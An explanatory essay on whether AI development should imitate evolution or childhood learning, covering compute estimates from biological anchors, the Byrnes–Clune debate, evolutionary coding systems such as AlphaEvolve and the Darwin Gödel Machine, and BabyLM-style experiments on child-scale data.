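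How far it should fall depends on whether these animals are on a path that could lead further. Chess programs beat every human at chess, yet nobody can turn their methods into general intelligence, and an octopus's brain may have similar limits. Shared ancestry is a further difficulty. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomies, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. The wormlike ancestor may have had some equally obscure feature, perhaps by luck, that made intelligence possible in all its descendants. Neurons may be an example, since Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once.

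Human-level intelligence could be fairly easy to evolve even though only one species has reached it, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user.

### What the age of the Earth adds

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about another billion, so humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing is evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. Nothing in biology suggests that the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, civilisations would mostly arise early, and ours did not. Carter concluded that the typical time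 is probably much longer than planets stay habitable, and that the few planets where intelligence evolves are lucky.

The same timing also limits how many lucky steps there could have been. A step is hard if, on average, it would take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares hard steps to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour, when the public hears only about the burglars who succeed. To the public, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both seem to have taken a fraction of an hour.

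The mathematics is short. Suppose that hard step i has a small constant chance rᵢ of happening in any given year, once the previous step is complete. The chance of completing n such steps in order within t years is then approximately

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × tⁿ / n!

Among planets that complete all n hard steps within their habitable period T, the share that finish by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ, because the probabilities of finishing by t and by T contain the same rates and the same n!, which cancel. We therefore can't infer from a successful planet's history how hard its steps were, but we can infer something about how many there were. For the Earth, t/T is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would finish as early as the Earth did. With seven, the share is 21%, the figure Hanson calculated, and with twenty it is about 1%. Shulman settles on a range of zero to seven hard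 steps.

The result rules out a history in which hundreds of lucky accidents helped evolution along, but it is consistent with a single step of almost any difficulty. The timing also would not show whether nervous systems tend to appear quickly but are mostly dead ends that block better designs.

How much evolution's hard steps matter to engineers depends on when they occurred. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. Shulman adds that early steps, such as the origin of multicellular life, matter less to AI because engineers already have computers and do not need to evolve bodies. If the improbable step was the evolution of neurons, engineers can study neurons in a laboratory. The worst case for them is a hard step between clever animals and humans, because that step would have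 produced the intelligence they are trying to build, and no other species has taken it.

Overall, the evolutionary argument is respectable but fairly weak. It counts against the most pessimistic theories but leaves open how much faster people can search than evolution did. Shulman notes that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern civilisation, so engineers are sometimes better placed. Judging whether they are better placed to build AI requires evidence about engineering, and current AI systems provide more of that than the fossil record does.

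### The price of rerunning evolution

If intelligence was not too hard to evolve, a large enough computer could produce it by generating, testing and varying artificial nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computation this would need. They start from the first nervous systems because computers run on electricity, so programmers don't need to recreate the chemistry of cells.

Testing takes the most computation, since each candidate has to grow, learn and act before anyone can tell how good it is. The estimate therefore counts neurons instead of organisms. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive. If each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. This is a high estimate, because most small insects have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiply the total by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect this figure,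 since before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

The next quantity is the cost of simulating a neuron. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP for each second of activity, and an electrically realistic one needs 1.2 million. More detailed models can cost 10,000 times as much again, or about 10¹⁰. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units can be a thousand times cheaper than the simple one, or about 1 FLOP per neuron. Finally, to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation has to run 10⁹ times faster than life. Multiplying these together gives

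10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

Shulman and Bostrom's inputs imply that simulating evolution in one year would take between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, or a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. They print the lower rate as 10³¹, a thousand times less than their inputs imply. The K computer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At the rate of progress they assume, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, ordinary improvement would take about 120 years to get from there to 10³⁴.

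A sensible programmer would not copy evolution so literally. Much natural selection is unrelated to intelligence, including the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Selection can also act against intelligence, because a larger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, and a long period of learning is of little use to an animal that is likely to be eaten young. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would leave the lower estimate at 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, far beyond any computer. A reduction of 25 would leave 3 × 10¹⁶, which the K computer could have done in three seconds. An estimate this uncertain can't show that the method is computationally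 feasible, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it is.

The total also leaves out the animals' environment. Evolution took place in the physical world, but a programmer would have to simulate surroundings rich enough to reward intelligence. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but at real-world speed that might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler artificial environment, designed to reward abstract reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. That seems reasonable, but nobody has shown how simple such an environment could be.

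Ajeya Cotra reached a similar total by a different method in 2020, in a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She compared the computation that developers could afford with several estimates of the computation it took to "train" the human brain, which she called biological anchors. According to Epoch AI, her evolution anchor assumes about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, and has a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Spread over a billion years, that is about 3,000 FLOP per second for each animal. A common laboratory nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure allows roughly 10 FLOP per second per neuron, near the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The two estimates agree partly because they rest on similar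 assumptions, so neither independently confirms the other.

### The computation in one lifetime

A child does not repeat evolution. Cotra's lifetime anchor counts only what a brain does between birth and the age of 32, which is about 10⁹ seconds. For the brain's speed, the usual source is a 2020 report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. He judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, although a simulation that follows the brain's biology in detail could need far more. Multiplying the two gives

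10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Carlsmith's main range for the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over a lifetime. He did not rule out much higher values, but thought it unlikely that the tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Epoch AI reports that Cotra started from a figure of about 10²⁷, rather than 10²⁴, and reached a final median of about 10²⁸. She thought the lower figures implausible partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, and the evolution anchor 10%.

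Developers have not published the computation behind many leading models, so several of the values below are outside estimates.

| Quantity | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | about 10²³ |
| One human lifetime, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10²⁴ |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025), among the largest with a public estimate | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
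| Cotra's lifetime anchor, median | about 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor, median | about 10⁴¹ |

PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022, but hardly anyone would say it had the abilities of an educated 32-year-old. GPT-4 used about twenty times a lifetime's computation and Grok 4 about five hundred times. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a lifetime's computation is not enough by itself to produce a mind like a person's. A child must then have an advantage in at least one of three things: its starting state, its method of learning or the experience it receives. This supports the case for the human template, because it suggests that children have something worth copying.

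The conclusion is uncertain because it depends on how much computation the brain performs and on what counts as general intelligence. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4's training used less than that, and Grok 4's used only slightly more. If the brain runs at 10²¹ FLOP per second, a lifetime takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and no publicly estimated training run comes close. Chen and colleagues, who hold that leading language models already have general intelligence, could say that it arrived within a few orders of magnitude of a lifetime's computation, so the lifetime figure was a fairly good guide. Those who agree with Marcus that high scores are not general intelligence will conclude that AI may need something other than more computation of the same kind.

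No training run is anywhere near the evolution anchor. It is about 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4.

### Whether biology can set a budget for machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The piece is a series of imaginary conversations, beginning in 1988 with Moravec's projection that machines would reach human-level intelligence around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AI systems are different designs, and that the amount of a resource one design uses does not show how much another will need. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean AI needs 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky thinks counting the brain's operations, or evolution's, is no more informative. He expected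 developers to find some new method that made these calculations irrelevant.

His objection applies fully to anyone who treats an anchor as a prediction. An AI might need less than the lifetime figure if its design is better, or more, because a child begins with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but defended it as a way to set limits. Setting a limit requires a weaker assumption than making a prediction. Designers will take a cheaper route than the biological one if it exists, so the cost of the biological route is roughly the most they should have to pay.

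This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, but the evolution anchor is a limit only if 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to evolve intelligence again. If intelligence on Earth took extraordinary luck, a single rerun would probably fail, and the compute required would be 10⁴¹ FLOP multiplied by the number of planets needed for one success. The anchor also depends on being able to simulate a suitable environment with little compute. Cotra also went beyond setting limits by combining her anchors into a probability distribution. She put most of the weight on estimates of how much training a neural network with the brain's processing power would need, and got a median date of about 2050.

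Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares that forecast with later events. He credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from larger training runs and would be smooth enough to measure. Her largest error was underestimating how fast training methods would improve, which had nothing to do with biology. She expected these improvements to make each unit of computation about 30% more effective every year, but the measured gain was about 200%. With growth in computation included, her approach implied that effective computation would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When John Crox put the measured values into a later version of the model, the forecast moved to about 2030.

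Alexander also finds that the extreme anchors barely affected Cotra's date, because the high and low ones cancelled out. She would have reached nearly the same date using only the estimate for a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days. In Alexander's view, the new method Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Biological quantities gave Cotra a usable scale but no information about engineers' methods, which determined how fast they moved along it.

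The biological figures are more useful for comparing how much computation it would take to reproduce evolution and a single lifetime of learning. On these estimates, evolution used about 17 orders of magnitude more computation than a lifetime does, so nearly all the computation behind an adult mind went into finding the brain a child is born with. Repeating that search would take more computation than developers could obtain. They can avoid it if they can design a good enough learner themselves, as the AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects them to.

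## Whether designers should copy evolution or learning within a lifetime

A developer who wants to imitate the process that produces human cognition has to choose between evolution and childhood, because they require different work. Copying evolution means building a search that produces many learners and keeps the best, while copying childhood means writing one learner and putting the effort into training it.

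### Two loops in a video game

Suppose a team builds a neural network to play Pac-Man. The network takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs moves. The team also writes a learning rule that adjusts the network's weights according to the score. The network improves as it plays 10,000 games. This training is the inner loop, and it corresponds to a lifetime of practice.

The team could then add an outer loop, a second program that creates 100 versions of the learner. The versions differ in their number of layers, how much one game can change the weights, and how strongly they favour unexplored parts of the maze. Each version starts with random weights and plays 10,000 games. The second program then compares the final scores, keeps the ten best designs, makes ten altered copies of each and deletes all the trained weights. One generation takes a million games but gives the outer loop only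 100 scores. The next generation inherits a better way of learning, but it has to learn the maze from the beginning.

Most teams leave out the second program. A researcher looks at the results, works out what went wrong and rewrites the learner by hand.

### Byrnes's case for writing the learner by hand

In 2021, Steven Byrnes argued that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, in this ordinary way. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes an alternative to a comparison common among AI safety researchers. In that comparison, the learning algorithm that edits a network during training corresponds to evolution, which edits the brain through natural selection, and the trained network corresponds to the brain.

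| In AI | On the evolution analogy | On Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who write the code | No counterpart | Evolution |
| The code for learning | Natural selection | The genome |
| Training | Evolution of the brain | Learning within a lifetime |
| The trained model | The human brain | How an adult thinks and acts |

The evolution analogy, as Byrnes defines it, requires an automated search to do most of the design work, so that programmers do not understand how the resulting AI learns. It also requires the AI to work without further use of the search. He accepts that developers may use automated search to choose the number of layers or the size of each learning step. People would still have done most of the design work in that case, because they would have written and understood the algorithm that the search adjusts.

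One of his arguments comes from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they designed their aircraft rather than evolving them. Similarly, people invented and programmed all the well-known learning algorithms.

Byrnes also argues that automated design works best for programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write. The computation matters because a search has to run its candidates many times. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can label thousands of pictures a second and nobody could write down everything about the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither, since it can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and, in Byrnes's view, rests on a few general principles, such as that something seen once will probably appear again.

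An early general learner might need months, or more than a year, to acquire common sense from scratch, and each result from an outer loop would take that long. Byrnes estimates that the outer loop would get only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust some settings but not to invent a learning algorithm. Running many learners in parallel would help, but only if the developer could afford many full-scale training runs.

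Finally, even if a search found a learner, that learner might run slowly. A programmer who knows that the learner needs to sort a list can use the computer's fast built-in operations. A search restricted to neural networks would have to build sorting out of matrix multiplications, which Byrnes thinks could make the learner slower by orders of magnitude.

Byrnes's prediction that people would design the learner has held up well so far. People designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the procedures for training it. His view of how the finished AI would work is less secure. He thought it would probably have to keep learning while in use, or else it would be like a person with amnesia. Language models can read an unfamiliar document and reason from it at length while their weights stay fixed. Byrnes considered something like this possible and called it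 the weakest part of his argument. But a model loses what it works out in a session unless someone saves it, so the comparison with amnesia still partly holds.

### Clune's case for automating the design

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, expected the opposite. He describes most AI research as a manual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and hope that somebody will combine them. He lists dozens of blocks, including attention, memory and curiosity, and asks how many more are undiscovered. Combining them would be hard because a block that works well with some may work badly with others. He instead proposes an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) that would learn as much of the design as possible. It would have to find the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments in which it learns.

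Clune's main evidence is the history of computer vision. Programmers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned everything from the images, and they performed better. Clune expects hand-designed learning algorithms to be replaced by learned ones too. By the time he wrote, automated searches had found architectures that beat hand-designed ones on major image-recognition tests.

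Clune adds that the automated approach is the only one researchers know can work, since evolution has already produced intelligence that way. But natural evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and he leaves open whether a simplified version could succeed with the computation developers will have. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe makes this question harder to answer, because people would see a success in their own past even if evolution almost always failed to produce intelligence elsewhere.

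The environments are probably the hardest part. A search could not get from bacteria to humans by selecting for scores on an intelligence test, because every organism would fail equally until something about as clever as a child had evolved. A fixed environment also limits what a learner can become. A program that practises Go against itself may become superhuman at Go, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry that way. Clune therefore wants the algorithm to keep generating new environments as its learners improve.

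Byrnes and Clune disagree mainly about how complicated a general learner has to be. If the learner rests on a few principles, people can write it, but if it needs hundreds of interacting parts, they may need a search to find the right combination. Language models are some evidence for Byrnes, since a fairly uniform network trained to predict text can do more than Clune's long list would suggest. But Clune expected hand-designed systems to lead for some years and thought either approach could reach general AI first, so language models don't refute him.

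### What evolutionary search had achieved by 2026

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines evolutionary search with a language model. A person provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The language model proposes changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies programs for the next round.

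Some of the results are new mathematics. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14. For two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's standard method. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers let the system rewrite a program that calculates a limit on the work needed to multiply very large matrices, then checked the result separately with exact arithmetic.

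AlphaEvolve is also used to develop AI itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system proposed a circuit that went into the company's next generation of AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of a large model. Both claims come from the company that sells the system. Beyer (2026) announces its general release to Google Cloud customers in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, and says that the customer supplies a baseline algorithm and the goals.

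The matrix program took about five hours to run, so AlphaEvolve could test many versions of it. It could not do this with a learner that needs months of training. AlphaEvolve's successes fit Byrnes's account of where search works well, although they show that search can find improvements to human programs that experts had missed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune helped to create, is closer to what he proposed. It starts with one coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

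After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran two weaker versions of the system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only its latest agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. Scores had dropped twice in the lineage that led to the best agent, and an archive lets a search recover from such drops. The improvements also carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

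But only the software around the language model evolved. The best agents had better editing tools and tried several solutions before choosing one. The model's weights and learning algorithm stayed the same, as did the rules people had set for selecting parents. Even so, one run took about two weeks. Related systems differ on some of these points. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves.

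It is harder to tell how much real invention takes place in such searches. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on problems in mathematics and programming. The most common edits changed only numerical settings. Edits to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to help. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. These findings partly support Byrnes's view that automated search mostly adjusts what people have designed, but the searches did sometimes find a better structure.

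These systems also differ from natural selection in that a language model trained on a huge amount of human code proposes the changes, whereas mutations are random. This makes them closer to Turing's experimenter, who can trace a weakness and think of a cure. If such systems eventually design a general learner, Byrnes will have been wrong that people would write it. But training that learner would still correspond to learning within a lifetime, because the AI would have taken over the engineer's job of designing it.

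### How much the genome can specify

The instructions evolution produces for building a brain have to fit in the genome, a limit the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. According to Byrnes, the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so there is less than one bit of genome for every 12,500 synapses. The genome therefore has to specify connections through general rules, such as which types of cell connect to each other, rather than list them individually.

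The comparison is rough because, as Byrnes later added, a brain's synapses do not all store separate information. For example, 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. He still concludes that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador gives more weight to the genome. He argues that animals learn quickly because their genes give them useful initial wiring, and that having to encode this wiring in a small genome may favour rules that work in many situations. The two views are compatible, since a genome too small to contain many facts can still contain a very good method for learning them.

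The genomic bottleneck is encouraging for designers because it means a description of a human-level learner can fit into less than a gigabyte, along with instructions for the rest of the body. But a short description can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

The bottleneck also helps clarify what pre-training corresponds to in human life. Pre-training arguably corresponds to evolution, because it starts from random weights, as no animal does, and produces a model that can learn new tasks quickly. Zador has suggested that training a network on labelled examples could equally be called supervised evolution, and Karpathy has described pre-training as a poor but practical substitute for evolution.

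The size and content of a pre-trained model suggest that pre-training is more like childhood learning than evolution. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, several hundred times the size of the human genome. Pre-training does not have to compress what it finds into a small set of rules for building a learner. GPT-3's weights record particular facts, such as the capital of France, which people learn rather than inherit. Training also keeps adjusting the same network, whereas evolution discards each brain and changes only the instructions for building the next.

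On balance, pre-training resembles learning within a lifetime more than evolution, but it differs from a child's learning in two ways. The network has to acquire from text whatever useful structure a child has at birth, and it learns without acting or choosing what to read. This suggests that developers could improve pre-training by giving the network a better starting state or by letting it take more part in its own learning.

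### Larger brains or accumulated culture

Evolution's largest apparent leap in intelligence came in the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees. Researchers who expect AI to advance suddenly often cite this leap, but its implications for AI depend on what caused it.

According to the brain-size account, humans developed technology mainly because their brains improved. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion. On this account, having three times as many neurons, and perhaps better connections between them, made individuals much better at reasoning, which led to technology. If so, a modest increase in a machine's size or a small change to its design might also produce a very large gain in ability.

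Brain size cannot be the whole explanation, because an African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, more than a human has. Size also explains the timing poorly, since human brains had reached roughly their present size by about 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

The cumulative-culture account explains the timing better. It holds that people became powerful when they could pass on enough of what they learned for each generation to build on the last. A chimpanzee may discover a good way to crack nuts, but most of what it learns dies with it. The account's weakness is that culture doesn't help an animal that can't absorb it. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to hold a conversation. The best explanation probably combines the two accounts, with changes to the brain enabling people to copy and talk, and culture then producing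 most of the growth in their abilities.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope uses the cultural account to argue that AI need not repeat the human leap. He is responding to the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow and methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one step in that time. Before culture, nearly all of what a brain learned was lost at death. If people then began to pass on even one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

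In Pope's view, the human leap came from ending a huge waste of learning. Billions of times more learning had happened in evolution's inner loop than in its outer loop, and the results had been lost. AI developers put most of their computation into one large model that keeps what it learns throughout training, rather than training millions of separate learners and deleting each one after a single outer step. They therefore have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope thinks rapid progress could still happen if AI systems contribute to AI research or collect their own training data, but he expects the jump to be smaller than the human one.

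Pope's argument is strong against treating the human leap as a general law about learning systems, but weaker as a forecast. If a change in the brain caused most of the leap, a small improvement in design could still matter a great deal. Deployed AI systems also lose some of what they learn, much as animals without culture do, because a model that solves a hard problem in one session may have to solve it again in the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by keeping each agent's improvements for its descendants. Developers could gain a lot by preserving what models learn in use if models spend far more time in use than in training, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

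The cultural account also makes the choice between copying evolution and copying learning within a lifetime less stark, because language models are already trained on much of human culture as text.

### A design with observation, action and control

Dupoux and colleagues propose copying both evolution and learning within a lifetime. An outer loop modelled on evolution would find the AI's starting state, and the AI would then learn throughout its life, as a child does. The design has three parts, called System A, System B and System M.

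System A learns by observing. It includes self-supervised learning, which language models also use, applied to sights and sounds. It works well with large amounts of data and can discover abstract patterns. But it has no way to select the data it needs, and because it only observes, it has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

System B learns by acting. It looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward:

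J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the action and r is the reward. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. System B can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts. This problem is worse when controlling a body than when playing a board game, because the number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints and other moving parts.

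Each system can make up for weaknesses in the other. System A can give System B a simpler description of the scene, a world model for planning, and a reward for exploring whatever System A predicts badly. System B can collect more useful data for System A by turning the head or picking something up. A child learning to tie a shoelace by watching needs both systems to work out what the other person's hands are doing, translate that into movements of their own smaller hands, and practise. Robot developers often avoid the translation by having a person operate the robot directly, which limits how many skills they can teach it.

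System M (for meta-control) controls which kind of learning takes place. It does not process images or plan movements itself, but monitors a few simple signals, such as uncertainty, the sight of a face looking at the learner, or low energy. In response, it connects or disconnects System A, System B, the senses, the muscles and a memory of past events. When a toy behaves unexpectedly, System M might direct the learner's attention to it and start a period of exploration. If a parent points at the toy, it might switch to learning from the parent. During sleep, it would shut off the senses and muscles and feed stored experiences to the other systems for reprocessing, which is called replay.

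Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M should be innate and fixed for life. They admit that this may seem extreme, because people learn new ways of learning at school. They answer that a fixed controller could still allow this if it focused on teachers and let the other two systems learn from what they say.

The three parts are hard to start separately. System A needs the data that System B collects, System B needs System A's description of the world, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues therefore want to optimise all three together. The outer loop searches for the artificial genome φ that gives the lowest value of

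L(A₀, …, A_K, B₀, …, B_K),

where φ sets the fixed System M as well as the starting states A₀ and B₀, and a lower L means a more successful life. People would write only L and the environments. The environments would begin simple and become more varied, so that the three parts could evolve together.

Developers have built many of the components, but not the complete system.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
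|---|---|---|
| System A | Models that learn from text, images, sound and video | The ability to choose its own data |
| System B | Programs that learn games and robot movements through reward | Efficient learning in open-ended settings |
| A and B together | MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it | Switching between ways of learning without an engineer's recipe |
| System M | Separate methods for choosing examples, rewarding curiosity and replaying surprising events | One controller that combines them |
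| Two-level optimisation | Searches for architectures, starting weights and learning rules, mostly in simple settings | A search that produces all three systems together |

Dupoux and colleagues call System M a blueprint and think that broad, fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. One reason is that the outer loop might need millions of simulated lives. A million lives, each covering three years of childhood, would add up to three million years of experience. A thousand simulators running in parallel, each a thousand times faster than real life, would still take three years to produce that much. The simulations would also need to be realistic enough to teach the learner something useful about the world.

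Byrnes expects programmers to abandon this kind of slow outer loop and design the learner themselves, and part of the proposal supports him. Dupoux and colleagues observe that many of the signals a controller needs are easy to compute. For example, a newborn's preference for faces comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. They take this as evidence that a search could find such signals, but it also suggests that people could program them. Developers could write a simple System M by hand and test it on a single learner, which would take far less computation than simulating a million childhoods.

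## Experiments that train models on what children see and hear

Researchers can test part of the idea that child development is a template for AI without simulating a whole childhood. They can record what real children see and hear, train a model on the recordings, and check whether it learns what the children learned. This method copies a child's experience but doesn't specify what kind of model should learn from it.

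### The data gap

Children learn to talk from far less language than a language model is trained on, a difference known as the data gap. For *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues recorded families at home for much of their children's first three years. One of these children heard roughly 10 million words a year. At that rate, a child would hear about 100 million words by the age of ten. Developers have trained some large language models on more than 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words, which is about 75,000 times as many. Children already communicate "in quite sophisticated ways" by the age of three, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024). By then they have heard perhaps 25 million words.

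But word counts leave out everything a child sees. Yann LeCun, who wrote the System A, B and M proposal with Dupoux and Malik, has argued that sight gives a small child at least as much raw data as a large language model gets from text. The two optic nerves contain about two million fibres. Suppose that each carries one byte a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. The child has then received

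2 × 10⁶ bytes per second × 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

Ten trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 4 × 10¹³ bytes, which is slightly less data than the child receives.

The calculation shows that word counts exaggerate the difference, but it doesn't show that sight explains how children learn to talk. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier, so the useful information is much less than 10¹⁴ bytes. Children born blind also learn to talk, so whatever lets a child learn language from so few words can't depend entirely on sight. Some of this ability may come from how the brain evolved.

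### Learning grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child encounters. Entrants in its main track may train a model on up to 100 million words, and a smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers' standard collection includes a lot of transcribed speech and children's books. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats on the sofa are asleep" and "The cats on the sofa is asleep". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

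The models learned grammar surprisingly well. In 2023, the winning BabyLM entries used an improved version of BERT, a network that learns by filling in missing words, and they beat some models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests. In 2024, the best entry combined filling in missing words with predicting the next one. Models also tended to score higher when they were trained with more computation on the same text. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report, says BabyLM showed that today's standard type of network can learn syntax from about as much language as a ten-year-old has encountered, but that researchers have not had the same success in teaching networks to understand the physical world.

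Many entrants in 2023 also tried curriculum learning, which means ordering the training material from easy to hard. A developer might start with short sentences or speech addressed to toddlers, then move on to encyclopaedia articles. Most of these attempts brought no clear benefit, and the successful ones brought small gains. This is evidence against the common intuition that children learn efficiently because they encounter simple things first.

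These results are limited evidence because sorting text by difficulty only roughly imitates what parents do. A parent who hears a child say "doggy" can reply "yes, a big doggy", adjusting the lesson to what the child has just learned, whereas an entrant who sorts a text collection fixes the order before the model has learned anything. The results are also of little use for judging the proposal by Aydin and colleagues to arrange training text from simple to complex, since they mainly aim to give a model good values, which the grammar tests do not measure.

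BabyLM also makes the task easier than a baby's because written text is already divided into words, whereas a baby hears a continuous stream of sound. But the task is harder in another respect, because a model trained only on text cannot see the cats on the sofa as a baby can.

### Matching words to things

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn what words refer to from one child's experience. The researchers used 61 hours of video from Sam, an Australian boy who wore a head camera on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. MIT Technology Review reports that the camera captured about 1% of his waking hours. The researchers paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances by his parents and other people in the room.

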